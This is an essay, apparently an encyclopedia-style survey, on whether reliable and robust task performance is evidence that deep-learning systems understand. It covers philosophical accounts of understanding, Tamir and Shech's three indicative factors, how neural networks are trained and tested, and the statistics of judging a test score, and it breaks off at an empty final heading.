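# Whether reliable and robust performance is evidence that deep-learning systems understand

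## What understanding is, and how a deep network learns

In deep learning, a computer program with a very large number of adjustable settings improves at a task by working through examples. Such programs recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and hold conversations, and their developers often say that the programs understand what they process. Philosophers have a much older debate about what understanding is, and it mostly concerns people. In 2023 Michael Tamir and Elay Shech applied this debate to deep learning in the journal *Synthese*, arguing that reliable and robust success at a task, along with certain features of how a system represents information internally, is evidence of understanding, and that researchers can measure it.

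Success of this kind bears on two easily confused questions, whether the system itself understands anything and whether people who use it come to understand what its training data describe. A storm-forecasting program might help meteorologists understand storms without itself understanding storms, or it might forecast very well without improving anyone's understanding of storms.

### Understanding and knowing facts

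A person can know that it is raining just by looking out of the window, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more effort, and what one understands has connected parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses this contrast to explain why several scholars of ancient philosophy prefer to translate the Greek *episteme* as "understanding" rather than "knowledge". For Plato and Aristotle, a person with *episteme* systematically grasped a subject, including its causes.

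Suppose a reliable source tells you that the moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall. You now know why they do, but the philosopher Duncan Pritchard observes that you would probably keep asking questions until you saw how the moon's pull produces the rise and fall. Philosophers call what you are still missing "grasp", and much of their disagreement is about what grasp is.

The target of understanding is what someone understands or is supposed to understand. People often come to understand a target through something else, as a visitor comes to understand the layout of Midtown Manhattan by studying a map. John Greco calls the map the "vehicle" of understanding and the streets its object. A trained program could be a vehicle for the scientists who use it, which is different from being the one who understands.

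Feeling that you understand something is poor evidence that you do. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can satisfy a listener. Henk de Regt later distinguished this feeling from understanding itself and argued that neither guarantees the other. Psychologists have found that many people believe they understand how pedals drive a bicycle forward until someone asks them to explain it. An obvious alternative is to look for evidence in what a person can do.

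### Practical, explanatory and objectual understanding

Practical understanding of a task shows in skilled activity, such as a child's ability to pick out the cats on a street. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is so. Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017) gives the example of Susan, who understands why the sky is blue. Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject matter, and people report it in sentences of the form "I understand X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* repeats Jonathan Kvanvig's examples of the presidency and politics.

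One can have practical understanding without the other kinds. A child may sort cats from dogs faultlessly and have no idea why cats have slit pupils, while a vet also understands cats' anatomy, behaviour and diseases. Alison Hills, Christoph Baumberger and Michael Stuart have each suggested that the other kinds might reduce to the practical kind, because explaining and inferring are also things people do. Whether or not they are right, the distinction matters for a program that recognises cats. Such a program is most naturally said to understand the task of telling cats from other things. The claim that it understands cats is far larger, and evidence for the smaller claim does not automatically support it.

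Understanding also comes in degrees, while knowledge of a single fact does not obviously do so. If a subject has many connected parts, one person can grasp more of the connections than another. Baumberger's *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019) separates three dimensions on which people committed to a theory of a subject can differ: how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how well justified their commitment is. How much understanding someone needs before we can simply say that they "understand" depends on the context. A philosophy lecturer understands first-order logic by the standards of a student's exam, but perhaps not by those of a committee that is also interviewing the great logician Alfred Tarski. So "does it understand?" may be a poor yes-or-no question to ask about a person, let alone a machine.

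### Accounts that start from ability

Several philosophers explain grasp by what it enables a person to do. Catherine Elgin wrote in 1993 that understanding physics involves "a capacity to operate successfully" and is not mainly a matter of knowing physical truths. De Regt likewise thinks that scientists understand something when they can do something hard with what they know, and that having the answer to a hard question is a different thing. In 2016 he and Victor Gijsbers added that a theory or model can give a scientist understanding only if the scientist can use it and using it reliably leads to scientific success. In the usual example, a car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict which other parts a change in one part will affect.

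Mark Newman's version concerns theories. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* (Newman 2012) examined how scientific explanation and scientific understanding are connected. In 2017, Newman proposed that a person understands a theory if and only if they can reliably use its principles to draw useful inferences, and by doing so reliably solve qualitative problems in its field. Solving a problem by a lucky guess therefore doesn't count. A student who can recite Newton's laws but can't use them to work out which way a block on a slope will slide doesn't meet this condition.

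Hills (2016) argues that understanding requires more than repeated success. To understand why a proposition *p* is true, where *q* is the reason, requires, in part, being able to draw a conclusion *p′* from a reason *q′*, where the new pair is similar to the old one but not identical. In her example, it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy. Someone can accept this on another person's word and have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. A person with what Hills calls "cognitive control" can apply the connection to other cases and judge, say, whether the same reason supports giving up a free weekend to work at a shelter. Knowledge doesn't require this ability, because one can know why *p* is true and still be unable to draw the right conclusion in a similar case.

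Daniel Wilkenfeld has offered two accounts, both concerning the mental processes behind performance. In the first, *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), he starts from the idea that understanding a thing has to do with being able to manipulate it, though the manipulation need only be mental. A thinker understands an object, in a given context, if the thinker has a mental representation of it and could make small changes to that representation to get a new representation of the object that supports useful inferences or actions. The mechanic fits this account too, since he or she has a mental picture of the engine, can change one detail of it (the fuel line is blocked), and can infer from the changed picture what the driver will notice. The context determines which changes matter and what counts as useful.

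Wilkenfeld's second account, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), is a rival to the first. On this account, one person understands an object better than another to the extent that he or she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and more minimal representation. Just before an exam, Wilkenfeld's students may have memorised a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he could not recite, but he can rebuild it from the basic facts, rules and heuristics he remembers. In graduate school he knew a student who had memorised a whole proof that a certain logical system is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. If the student had forgotten one trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost.

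To make "minimal" precise, Wilkenfeld borrows a measure from statistics, the minimum description length. It is the smallest total you can get by adding the length of a general hypothesis about the data to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. For example, a string of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1, except for ten misprints, takes 1,000 bits to write out literally. If the rule "alternate, starting with 0" takes 50 bits to state, and each misprint needs about 10 bits to give its position, the rule and its exceptions take roughly 150 bits. A string of coin tosses has no such rule, so its description can't be shortened this way.

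One objection is that some compression has nothing to do with understanding. A program might shrink a file containing a proof by detecting that certain symbols often occur together. Wilkenfeld accepts this, but answers that his account describes understanding in persons, who could hardly store a proof that way. This answer protects the account but makes it harder to apply to machines. A machine may compress in exactly the ways he sets aside, so the fact that it compresses is little evidence that it understands.

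### Explanation first

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Michael Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year may fully grasp their own explanation, but they do not understand how the canyon formed because that explanation is false. A person can also have a correct explanation without grasping it. Someone who knows Newton's laws, and knows from a trustworthy informant that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, does not understand Kepler's laws if they don't see how the entailment works.

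Strevens argues, against de Regt, that understanding a phenomenon does not require the ability to construct explanations of it. Many people understand the tides but lack the mathematical creativity or physical imagination to construct an explanation of them from gravitational physics. He allows that understanding a theory, as opposed to a phenomenon, may consist in being able to use it. He writes that the ability to construct an explanation is "no doubt strong evidence for understanding", though not a precondition. In philosophers' terms, the ability is an indicator of understanding but not constitutive of it. It gives good but defeasible reason to think that understanding is present, but it is not part of what understanding is.

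The tides example is a less clear objection to Hills. Someone who could follow the explanation line by line, but had no idea whether a heavier moon would raise higher tides, would hardly seem to understand it. Strevens can reply that grasping an explanation includes seeing how its parts fit together, which may be enough to answer such questions. With that reply, the two positions are quite close on what someone who understands can do, but they still differ on whether understanding requires a correct explanation.

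The views of Strevens and Hills came closer again with *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (Strevens 2024), which now treats grasping a property as being able to recognise its instances. Most dog owners could not say what makes an animal a dog, but they can recognise one, and that is enough for them to follow an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell. Grasp improves with accuracy and with the range of instances one can recognise. A biology student who has memorised a few formulas for "effective population" (an adjusted population size that makes simplified models of breeding more accurate) has only a slight grasp of it, because the student gets the textbook cases right but is stuck on the rest. Strevens still disagrees with Hills about whether grasp requires being able to do more with the information. He thinks a child who has just learned the definition of a prime number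 has a firm grasp of it, even though the child can recognise primes and do almost nothing else with them.

This sounds rather like a description of a good image classifier, but Strevens is writing about thinkers, and he treats grasp as a first step toward explanatory understanding. A program that recognised every cat would still have no explanation of anything about cats.

Kareem Khalifa has a different objection to the ability accounts. He agrees that understanding involves abilities but finds them ["especially unspecial"](#), because scientists already exercise them whenever they test explanations and discard the bad ones. Emily Sullivan similarly argues that knowledge in general requires abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, one must be able to get the colour right when it changes. If they are right, new abilities do not distinguish understanding from knowledge,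 although a test of ability might still help to tell who has either.

### How a network learns to recognise cats

Suppose a programmer wants software to detect whether a photograph contains a cat. Each photograph is a 64-by-64 grid of grey dots, which a computer stores as a list of 4,096 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The software is an estimator, a mathematical function that turns the list *x* into an estimate *ŷ*, here the probability that the photograph contains a cat. The estimate also depends on the function's parameters, a set of adjustable numbers usually written *θ*. If the parameters are set at random, the estimates are worthless.

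To improve them, the programmer collects photographs and labels each one, with *y* = 1 for a cat and *y* = 0 for anything else. A loss function then scores each estimate against its label. One common choice takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the estimator gave to the correct answer. If the picture shows a cat and the estimate is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at an estimate of 0.1 it is about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss small:

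θ* = the value of θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of labelled photographs, *L* is the loss and *f* is the estimator. In practice, a training program works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, and nobody writes in rules about features such as whiskers.

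In a deep network the estimator is a chain of simpler functions, or layers. The first layer computes many different weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers and passes each sum through an activation function, which might, for instance, replace every negative value with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output:

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁),  h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂),  and so on up to ŷ

The weights *W* and the offsets *b* are the parameters, and *σ* is the activation function. Without *σ*, the network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the list of numbers that a hidden layer produces for a given picture is its representation of that picture. Even a single hidden layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 100 has 409,600 weights and 100 offsets to adjust.

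Before deep learning became common, engineers designed many of the intermediate quantities by hand, choosing to compute edges or the outlines of ears, for example, so they knew what those quantities stood for. Deep networks learn such quantities through training, and researchers then have to find out what they stand for. This is why the networks' internal representations interest philosophers.

A low loss on the training photographs proves little by itself, because a network with enough parameters can fit their peculiarities. Programmers therefore divide their data. Out of 10,000 photographs, they might use 8,000 as training data and 1,000 as validation data, to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. The last 1,000 are test data, which they don't use until the end. If the finished classifier is wrong on 1% of the training pictures and 12% of the test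 pictures, its generalisation error is the gap of 11 percentage points (some textbooks use the term for the test error itself). A gap that wide is the usual sign of overfitting, in which the network has fitted peculiarities of its training set.

All 10,000 photographs came from one source, and so from one distribution, meaning the probabilities with which that source produces each possible picture. Pet owners' snapshots have a different distribution from the images a night-time security camera produces. A good score on the test data is evidence of how well the network will perform on further snapshots, but not direct evidence of how well it will perform on the camera's images.

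Training a network from scratch takes a great deal of data, so programmers often start with one that has already been trained on a broader task, a stage called pretraining. A network pretrained on millions of varied pictures already turns photographs into useful representations. To make it tell Siamese cats from Burmese, the programmer can replace its final layer and train it a little further, perhaps on a few hundred pictures. This further training is called fine-tuning. Language models are pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words across enormous collections of text, which needs no hand-labelling because the text already contains the answers. Fine-tuning can then adapt the same network to translate or answer questions. The largest models can sometimes do such tasks without fine-tuning, given only a few worked examples or a plain instruction in the input.

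### How "understanding" entered the vocabulary

For a long time, few AI researchers would have said that any of this amounted to understanding. According to *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), researchers broadly agreed that face-recognition software does not understand that a face is part of a body, and that translation software does not understand the sentences it translates. These systems failed in ways that nobody predicted, and researchers took this brittleness as a sign that the systems lacked understanding.

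In 2015 a deep network beat the human benchmark on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and in 2018 a Microsoft team reported parity with human translators on a standard set of news stories. Language researchers were meanwhile building tests with "understanding" in their names. The designers of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which appeared in 2018, hoped to encourage models whose understanding went beyond superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs. A harder version, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. Their tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The Google team that developed BERT, a pretrained language model, described one part of its training as a way to get a model that understands how sentences relate. In 2020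 another Google team was more cautious and put "understand" in quotation marks.

Models overtook the non-expert human score on GLUE within about a year. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, did surprisingly well on tasks of this kind, and in 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, often equalled or surpassed people on them. Neither benchmark now separates the leading models. Mitchell and Krakauer argue that calling a test "reading comprehension" or "commonsense reasoning" assumes that doing well on it requires humanlike understanding, which nobody had established. They also describe the "Eliza effect", people's tendency to credit machines with understanding on very slight signs of humanlike behaviour. It is named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s whose users felt that it understood them.

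A 2022 survey asked specialists in language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Models have improved enormously since then, but better scores could not settle the disagreement, because it was partly about what "understand" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), find that AI researchers still have no common account of understanding. They recommend that anyone who asks whether a system understands should specify the system and what it is supposed to understand, since "language" might mean the meanings of words or the rules of English syntax. They also point out that researchers who report a benchmark score often leave it unclear whether they take the score to be understanding or only evidence of it.

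## Tamir and Shech's argument

Deep-learning researchers were using the word "understanding" freely, and Tamir and Shech asked whether anything in philosophy supported that usage. They looked for features that several theories of understanding treat as important, without defending any one theory, and then for ways to measure those features in a network.

1. Philosophers treat three factors as telling of understanding: reliable and robust performance of a task, information relevance, and well-structured representation.
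2. Each factor has a counterpart in deep learning that researchers can measure, and that a network can have to a greater or lesser degree.
3. What is telling of understanding in a person is also evidence, though defeasible, of understanding in a machine.
4. Therefore, measuring the counterparts gives graded evidence about how far a machine understands its task.

Tamir and Shech defend the first two steps at length and leave the third largely implicit. Their conclusion depends on the third step because the philosophers they draw on were writing about people. They are concerned with practical understanding, and set aside whether a network could understand a theory or why something happened.

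### A child learns to identify cats

Suppose a child can identify every cat in the neighbourhood. This is some sign that the child understands how to identify cats, but the child may have memorised each animal. If a new cat moves in next door, a child who recognises it as a cat, and who doesn't call the neighbour's terrier a cat, is reliable, which means succeeding on further cases of the same task. A robust child can also manage different but related tasks, such as picking out the cats in a cartoon or seeing that a leopard is a big cat. Tamir and Shech base this on Hills's requirement that someone who understands can handle cases that are similar but not identical.

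A network's reliability corresponds to low error on new data from the same source as its training data. Its robustness corresponds to how little further training it needs to do a new task.

Their second factor, information relevance, is the ability to represent what a task requires and leave out the rest. A child who is thrown off by a cat's new collar, or by a cat sitting on the countertop instead of the usual sofa, understands the task less well than one who ignores such details. What counts as relevant depends on the context. Wilkenfeld points out that the fonts in a logic textbook are technically information about logic, but they don't matter to anyone marking a logic exam. Two children might give the same answers all week while one of them is attending to the sofa, so this factor concerns what goes on inside the child. Researchers can estimate how much a network's hidden layer keeps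 of the information the correct label depends on, and how much other information it discards.

Tamir and Shech illustrate the third factor, well-structured representation, by comparing two drivers. One has memorised a separate list of directions for every journey between places in a city, and the other has learned a map. With 20 places, the first driver needs 380 lists, counting each direction of travel separately, and many of them repeat the same stretches of road. The map contains each stretch once. If roadworks close a street, every list that uses it fails, while the driver with the map can find a way round. Even if neither driver has memorised anything irrelevant, the second has organised the information better, so there is less to remember and a small disturbance does less harm.

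Two children could differ in a similar way. One might remember separately how cats look when they sit, sleep and run, while the other has a general idea of how a cat's body fits together and so recognises a cat in a pose neither child has seen. Researchers check whether a network's hidden layer places pictures with the same label close together, and whether it represents features that vary separately, such as an object's size and the angle of view, along separate dimensions.

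The three factors overlap. For example, a child who ignores collars will also do better with new cats. Tamir and Shech accept that information relevance is not entirely separate from performance.

### Indicative and constitutive factors

Tamir and Shech cite several philosophers who consider at least one of these factors constitutive of understanding. They take no position on this themselves and call the factors "indicative", meaning only that the factors are defeasible evidence of understanding.

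Tamir and Shech do not claim that the three factors are jointly sufficient for understanding, so they leave open that a system could have all three and still not understand. They also do not claim that any algorithm they knew of had any factor to a high enough degree to count as understanding. They allow that there may be other factors, and they do not say how much evidence would justify a verdict. They deny that the networks they discuss have minds, but they think researchers can measure the factors without first deciding whether understanding requires a mind.

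Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, also distinguish understanding from its indicators, but they take a position on what understanding is as well as on what indicates it. In their view, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps to predict and compress data about it. Their indicators include concise explanations from principles, accurate predictions, success on hard cases, answers to what-if questions, and mistakes that follow a pattern. They can explain why these indicators work, since a person could hardly do all of this consistently without such a model. Tamir and Shech have no such explanation because they stay neutral about what understanding is. They also treat an organised internal representation as only an indicator of understanding, whereas for Queloz and Beckmann it is close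 to being understanding itself.

Tamir and Shech argue that indicators can provide evidence of understanding without defining it. This is their reply to the possible objection that indicators are too weak, and that anyone assessing machines should first say what understanding is. Both evidence and understanding come in degrees, they argue, and tools for measuring and comparing the evidence are useful before anyone agrees on how much is enough. This seems right, since doctors could diagnose measles from its rash long before anyone had identified the virus. But those doctors also had some experience of how often other illnesses cause a similar rash. A measurement of a network can be very precise and still be poor evidence of understanding if systems that don't understand usually get the same result.

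### How much a good result is worth

The likelihood ratio expresses this. It is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the hypothesis is false. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that, before any test, the probability that a certain system understands a task is 0.2, and that systems that understand the task pass the test 90% of the time. If systems that don't understand it pass 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a pass gives

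P(understands, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

If only 10% of the systems without understanding pass, the ratio is 9, and the same pass gives

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The system did equally well in both cases. They differ only in how easily a system without understanding could have done the same, which we can't learn by measuring this one system. On the easier test, a failure would have been more informative than a pass, because it would have lowered the probability that the system understands from 0.2 to about 0.06.

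If the factors were independent, three indicators with a ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 27 and would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.87. If the three always occurred together, the second and third would add nothing, and the probability would rise only to about 0.43. Tamir and Shech's factors overlap, so three good scores are weaker evidence than multiplying their ratios would suggest, though nobody has established how much weaker.

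The calculation also helps show what Tamir and Shech keep when they turn constitutive factors into indicators. If a factor is necessary for understanding, then everything that understands has it, so finding it can't count against understanding. But it may be very weak evidence for understanding, just as a pile of logs in a garden is hardly a sign of fire, even though fire needs fuel.

The 0.69 above is also the probability that the system understands, by whatever standard we have chosen, not the degree to which it understands. We might be almost certain that a system understands its task a little, or think there is a small chance that it understands it very well. "Graded evidence" could refer to either the probability or the degree of understanding. Tamir and Shech say that both evidence and understanding come in degrees, so they need to distinguish the two scales.

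### The cat gate

We can sometimes tell who understands something better without deciding how much is enough to count as understanding. Wilkenfeld gives the example of his six-year-old daughter, who knows that he was late home because a meeting ran long. His spouse has sat through such meetings and could say much more about what makes them overrun, so she understands his lateness better, whether or not the daughter "really" understands it.

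Tamir and Shech make a similar comparison with machines. They imagine a gate that should open only for cats, with three possible operators. The first is a person, who is assumed to understand the task. The second is an infrared sensor that detects the amount of heat a cat gives off, so a mouse doesn't trigger it. The third is a deep network trained to recognise cats. They grant that neither device has the person's understanding, and ask whether the network is "closer" to it than the sensor is.

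Tamir and Shech think the three factors give us grounds for saying that the network differs from the sensor. The sensor receives a yes-or-no signal and opens the gate when the heat is right. The network transforms an image through several layers, which researchers could examine to find out which features it ignores and which it separates. The network might also correctly keep the gate closed to a cat-sized dog, which the sensor would let through.

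The dog does show that the network could distinguish animals that the sensor can't. But suppose we replace the sensor with a microchip reader that opens the gate for any chip registered to a cat. It would turn away every dog and admit every chipped cat, perhaps with fewer mistakes than the network, but nobody would say that it understood how to identify cats. So performance at the gate can't be enough to show that the network understands more than the sensor. Tamir and Shech could answer that the reader is useless with strays and has no representation of what cats look like. The second part of that answer appeals to the two internal factors, so their argument would then depend mostly on those factors.

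Those factors don't clearly favour the network. As long as only cats and mice visit, the heat sensor's signal contains everything needed to decide whether to open the gate, and nothing about collars, lighting or the hedge in the background. The sensor therefore scores extremely well on information relevance as defined, quite possibly better than the network. It falls behind only once dogs start to visit. Tamir and Shech could reply that engineers picked out the relevant quantity for the sensor, while the network had to extract it from thousands of pixels. That difference is real, but it concerns how each device acquired its representation, which none of the three factors covers.

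"Closer" also suggests a single scale, with the person at one end. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, argues that we judge understanding on more than one dimension. Queloz and Beckmann grade the depth of understanding by how compressed and accurate a model is and how wide a range of data it covers. The sensor would score higher on compression, but the network would score higher on range and, once dogs visit, on accuracy. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, observes that Tamir and Shech's own indicators don't always occur together across systems and tasks.

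Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the same language model may handle one task with a sophisticated internal mechanism and another with a crude rule of thumb. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task, instead of where the whole model belongs on a scale of understanding.

The example gives no way to weigh these dimensions, so I can't call the network closer to the person. It does support the narrower claim that a good network would do the job better than the heat sensor at a gate that dogs also visit, and that it would have internal representations worth examining.

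### Evidence from human understanders

The step from people to machines is weaker than it looks, because how strongly passing a test supports understanding depends on who takes it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to catch them. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand in the ways people do.

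To check, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, the models misjudged whether something was an example of it in over a quarter of cases, where guessing would be wrong in half. When they had to produce or edit an example, they failed about 40% of the time. A good definition was therefore much weaker evidence of understanding in these models than it is in people. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so the percentages are out of date. Even so, a false-positive rate learned from people may be wrong for a machine, however capable it is.

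Tamir and Shech's argument is stronger here than one that relies on exam scores. Defining a haiku and writing one are different tasks, so a test of robustness across tasks could have exposed the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found. Queloz and Beckmann raise the problem that two agents may have the same record of success while only one has the grasp of structure needed for unfamiliar cases. Looking inside the network also helps to tell such agents apart.

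But the internal factors also have human origins. Wilkenfeld meant his account of compression for people and counts its tie to human thinking as a merit, so anyone who applies his criteria to networks needs a reason to think that compact, relevant representations are a sign of understanding in them too.

Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) avoids the problem by defining a kind of understanding that could apply to machines from the start. A system has this understanding if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks some property of the target without memorising it, if stable principles connect the model's terms to the target's, and if the system can use the model to derive that property, at least approximately. A child who can sort unfamiliar pets into dogs and cats meets the standard, even if the child can't say how. This definition removes the need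 to argue from people to machines, but Freeborn does not claim to analyse the ordinary concept of understanding. A sceptic could therefore accept that a network understands in this sense and still doubt that it understands in the sense that people do.

### Evidence from rival accounts

The accounts that supply the factors also contradict one another. Tamir and Shech use two of Wilkenfeld's theories, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the two are rivals. According to the earlier theory, understanding a proof means being able to correct small mistakes in it and adapt it to other logical systems, but according to the later one, those abilities are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it.

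Philosophers disagree about whether understanding why something is so is just a kind of knowledge. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, describes this as among the most debated issues in the field. De Regt and Hills, two of Tamir and Shech's main sources on performance, both deny that such understanding is just a kind of knowledge. If their opponents are right, performance may still be good evidence of understanding, but partly because it is evidence of knowledge.

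This doesn't necessarily defeat the argument. If people who disagree about what understanding is still agree on its signs, their agreement is reassuring because the signs don't depend on any one theory being true. Performance has this kind of support, since even Strevens, who rejects de Regt's ability account, treats the ability to construct an explanation as strong evidence of understanding. The other two factors had much less support in 2023, when Tamir and Shech drew them almost entirely from Wilkenfeld.

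Compact internal structure has since gained more defenders, but they disagree about its role. Wilkenfeld holds that understanding, at least in people, is the useful compression of information. Freeborn considers compression necessary but not sufficient, since a network can compress its training data by relying on accidental features of the data. Queloz and Beckmann consider compression a by-product of having a good model. On Wilkenfeld's theory, a sprawling, disorganised representation would therefore count heavily against a network that performed superbly. Morita, who thinks we should judge understanding by what someone achieves, would have more reason to look at the performance. Tamir and Shech's framework would score both, but it has no rule for combining the scores.

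## Reliable success on new cases of the same task

To find out whether a network is reliable in Tamir and Shech's sense, researchers test it on cases that it did not meet in training but that come from the same source. For a classifier, the simplest measure is the share of cases it gets wrong:

E_train = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ], over the N training cases

E_test = (1/M) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) ≠ yⱼ], over the M test cases

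generalisation error = E_test − E_train

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the network's answer f(x) differs from the correct label y, and 0 when they match.

Tamir and Shech look for low values of all three. A small gap isn't enough, since a classifier that tosses a coin has a gap close to zero but is wrong about half the time on both sets. A low training error isn't enough either. Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024) point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a deep network can fit white noise extremely well and then do very badly on the next batch of noise.

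Tamir and Shech take a new case to be an unseen case of the kind the source produces, so a network is reliable only relative to a source. They restrict new cases in this way because almost every possible picture looks like the static on an untuned television, and failing to say whether static contains a cat shouldn't count against anyone. A 64-by-64 picture is a list of 4,096 numbers. Even if each dot had to be pure black or pure white, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible pictures, or about 10¹²³³, and photographs of any kind would make up a vanishingly small part of them. The pictures a source produces differ in relatively few ways, such as the animal's pose, the light and the distance, so they too are only a tiny part of the space of possible pictures.

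### How far to trust a test score

The test error is only an estimate of the true error, which is the probability that the network is wrong about a case drawn from the source. Statisticians can bound how far apart the two are likely to be. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

P(|E_test − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Mt²)

With 1,000 test photographs and t = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.013, so the chance that the test result is off by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. The bound holds however many parameters the network has and however it works internally.

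Grote and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies before anyone draws the test cases, because an unlucky draw can still mislead, and that programmers can use a test set only once. Suppose a programmer trains 20 networks, each with a true error of 12%, and picks the one that does best on 1,000 test pictures. If the networks make their mistakes independently, luck alone will typically bring the winner's test error down to about 10%. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that whole research fields do something similar, because most of their work relies on a few popular datasets. Strictly speaking, a designer who has read a paper that used some test data shouldn't test a new network on the same data.

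In principle, statistical learning theory can also guarantee a level of performance on new cases from the training data alone, if the programmer searches only a limited class of functions. Deep networks can represent such a wide range of functions that these guarantees become empty, and researchers still have no accepted theory of why the networks do as well as they do on new cases. The evidence for their reliability therefore comes mostly from the test data.

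### How many questions are enough

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) proposes a test with specific numbers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding as passing this test, but the statistics are useful whether or not that definition is right.

They define a domain by a set of questions, a probability distribution over the questions, a set of possible answers and a function that scores each answer from 0 (absurd) to 1. One of the possible answers is "I don't know", which might score well on a question that nobody can answer and very badly on 1 + 1. A system passes if its average score over the distribution reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and its probability of giving an absurd answer stays below a ceiling, such as 0.001. Without the ceiling, a system could pass by answering 95% of arithmetic questions perfectly and giving a million as the answer to all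 the others.

Most interesting domains contain far too many questions to ask them all, so the examiner draws a random sample. If the true rate of absurd answers is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001, the examiner needs a test so long that a system with a rate of 0.001 would get through it without an absurd answer at most 5% of the time:

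0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 questions without an absurd answer. After 100 questions without one, the examiner could say only that the rate of absurd answers is probably below 3%.

Showing that a system's average is high enough takes far fewer questions than showing that its absurd answers are rare enough, because it takes a long test to show that something rare is very rare. If a system averages 0.9 over 100 questions, the examiner can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81. A system can still pass with a few absurd answers. With three in 10,000, the upper bound on the rate is about 0.00094, just under the ceiling. Leyton-Brown and Shoham decided against a ceiling of zero, partly because no finite sample could show that a system met it, and partly because we still say that people understand a subject when they have an occasional odd lapse.

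A stricter ceiling on the rate of absurd answers soon makes testing expensive. For a 95% chance of no absurd answers in the next 100 questions, the rate has to be about 0.0005 or lower, and the test needs nearly 6,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. If people grade the answers at $10 each, a test of that length costs $100,000, and the examiners have to start again whenever the developers retrain the model.

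To reduce the number of questions needed, Leyton-Brown and Shoham let the system show its working, as pupils do at school. A system that reveals a correct method can get credit for every question to which the method applies. In their example, half of the questions are about multiplication and half are about literature, and the system reveals its procedure for multiplying. The examiner then asks only about literature. Because literature is half of the domain, an absurdity rate of 0.002 there keeps the overall rate at 0.001, so about 1,500 literature questions without an absurd answer are enough.

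This saving assumes that the system used the method it gave and that it would use that method on every question the method covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the second assumption "even more optimistic" than the first. They accept only unambiguous procedures, such as computer code or a lookup in a particular table, and not just any convincing paragraph. Their caution is justified, because the language models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested could define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Accepting those definitions would have given the models credit for questions they were going to get wrong. If the system writes a program and a computer runs it on every question, both assumptions hold, but the examiner is then mostly testing the program.

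Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models could pass in very narrow domains, such as the capitals of countries, but did not understand any nontrivial domain. They based this on a worked example and general experience with the models' absurd answers.

### Errors on simple questions

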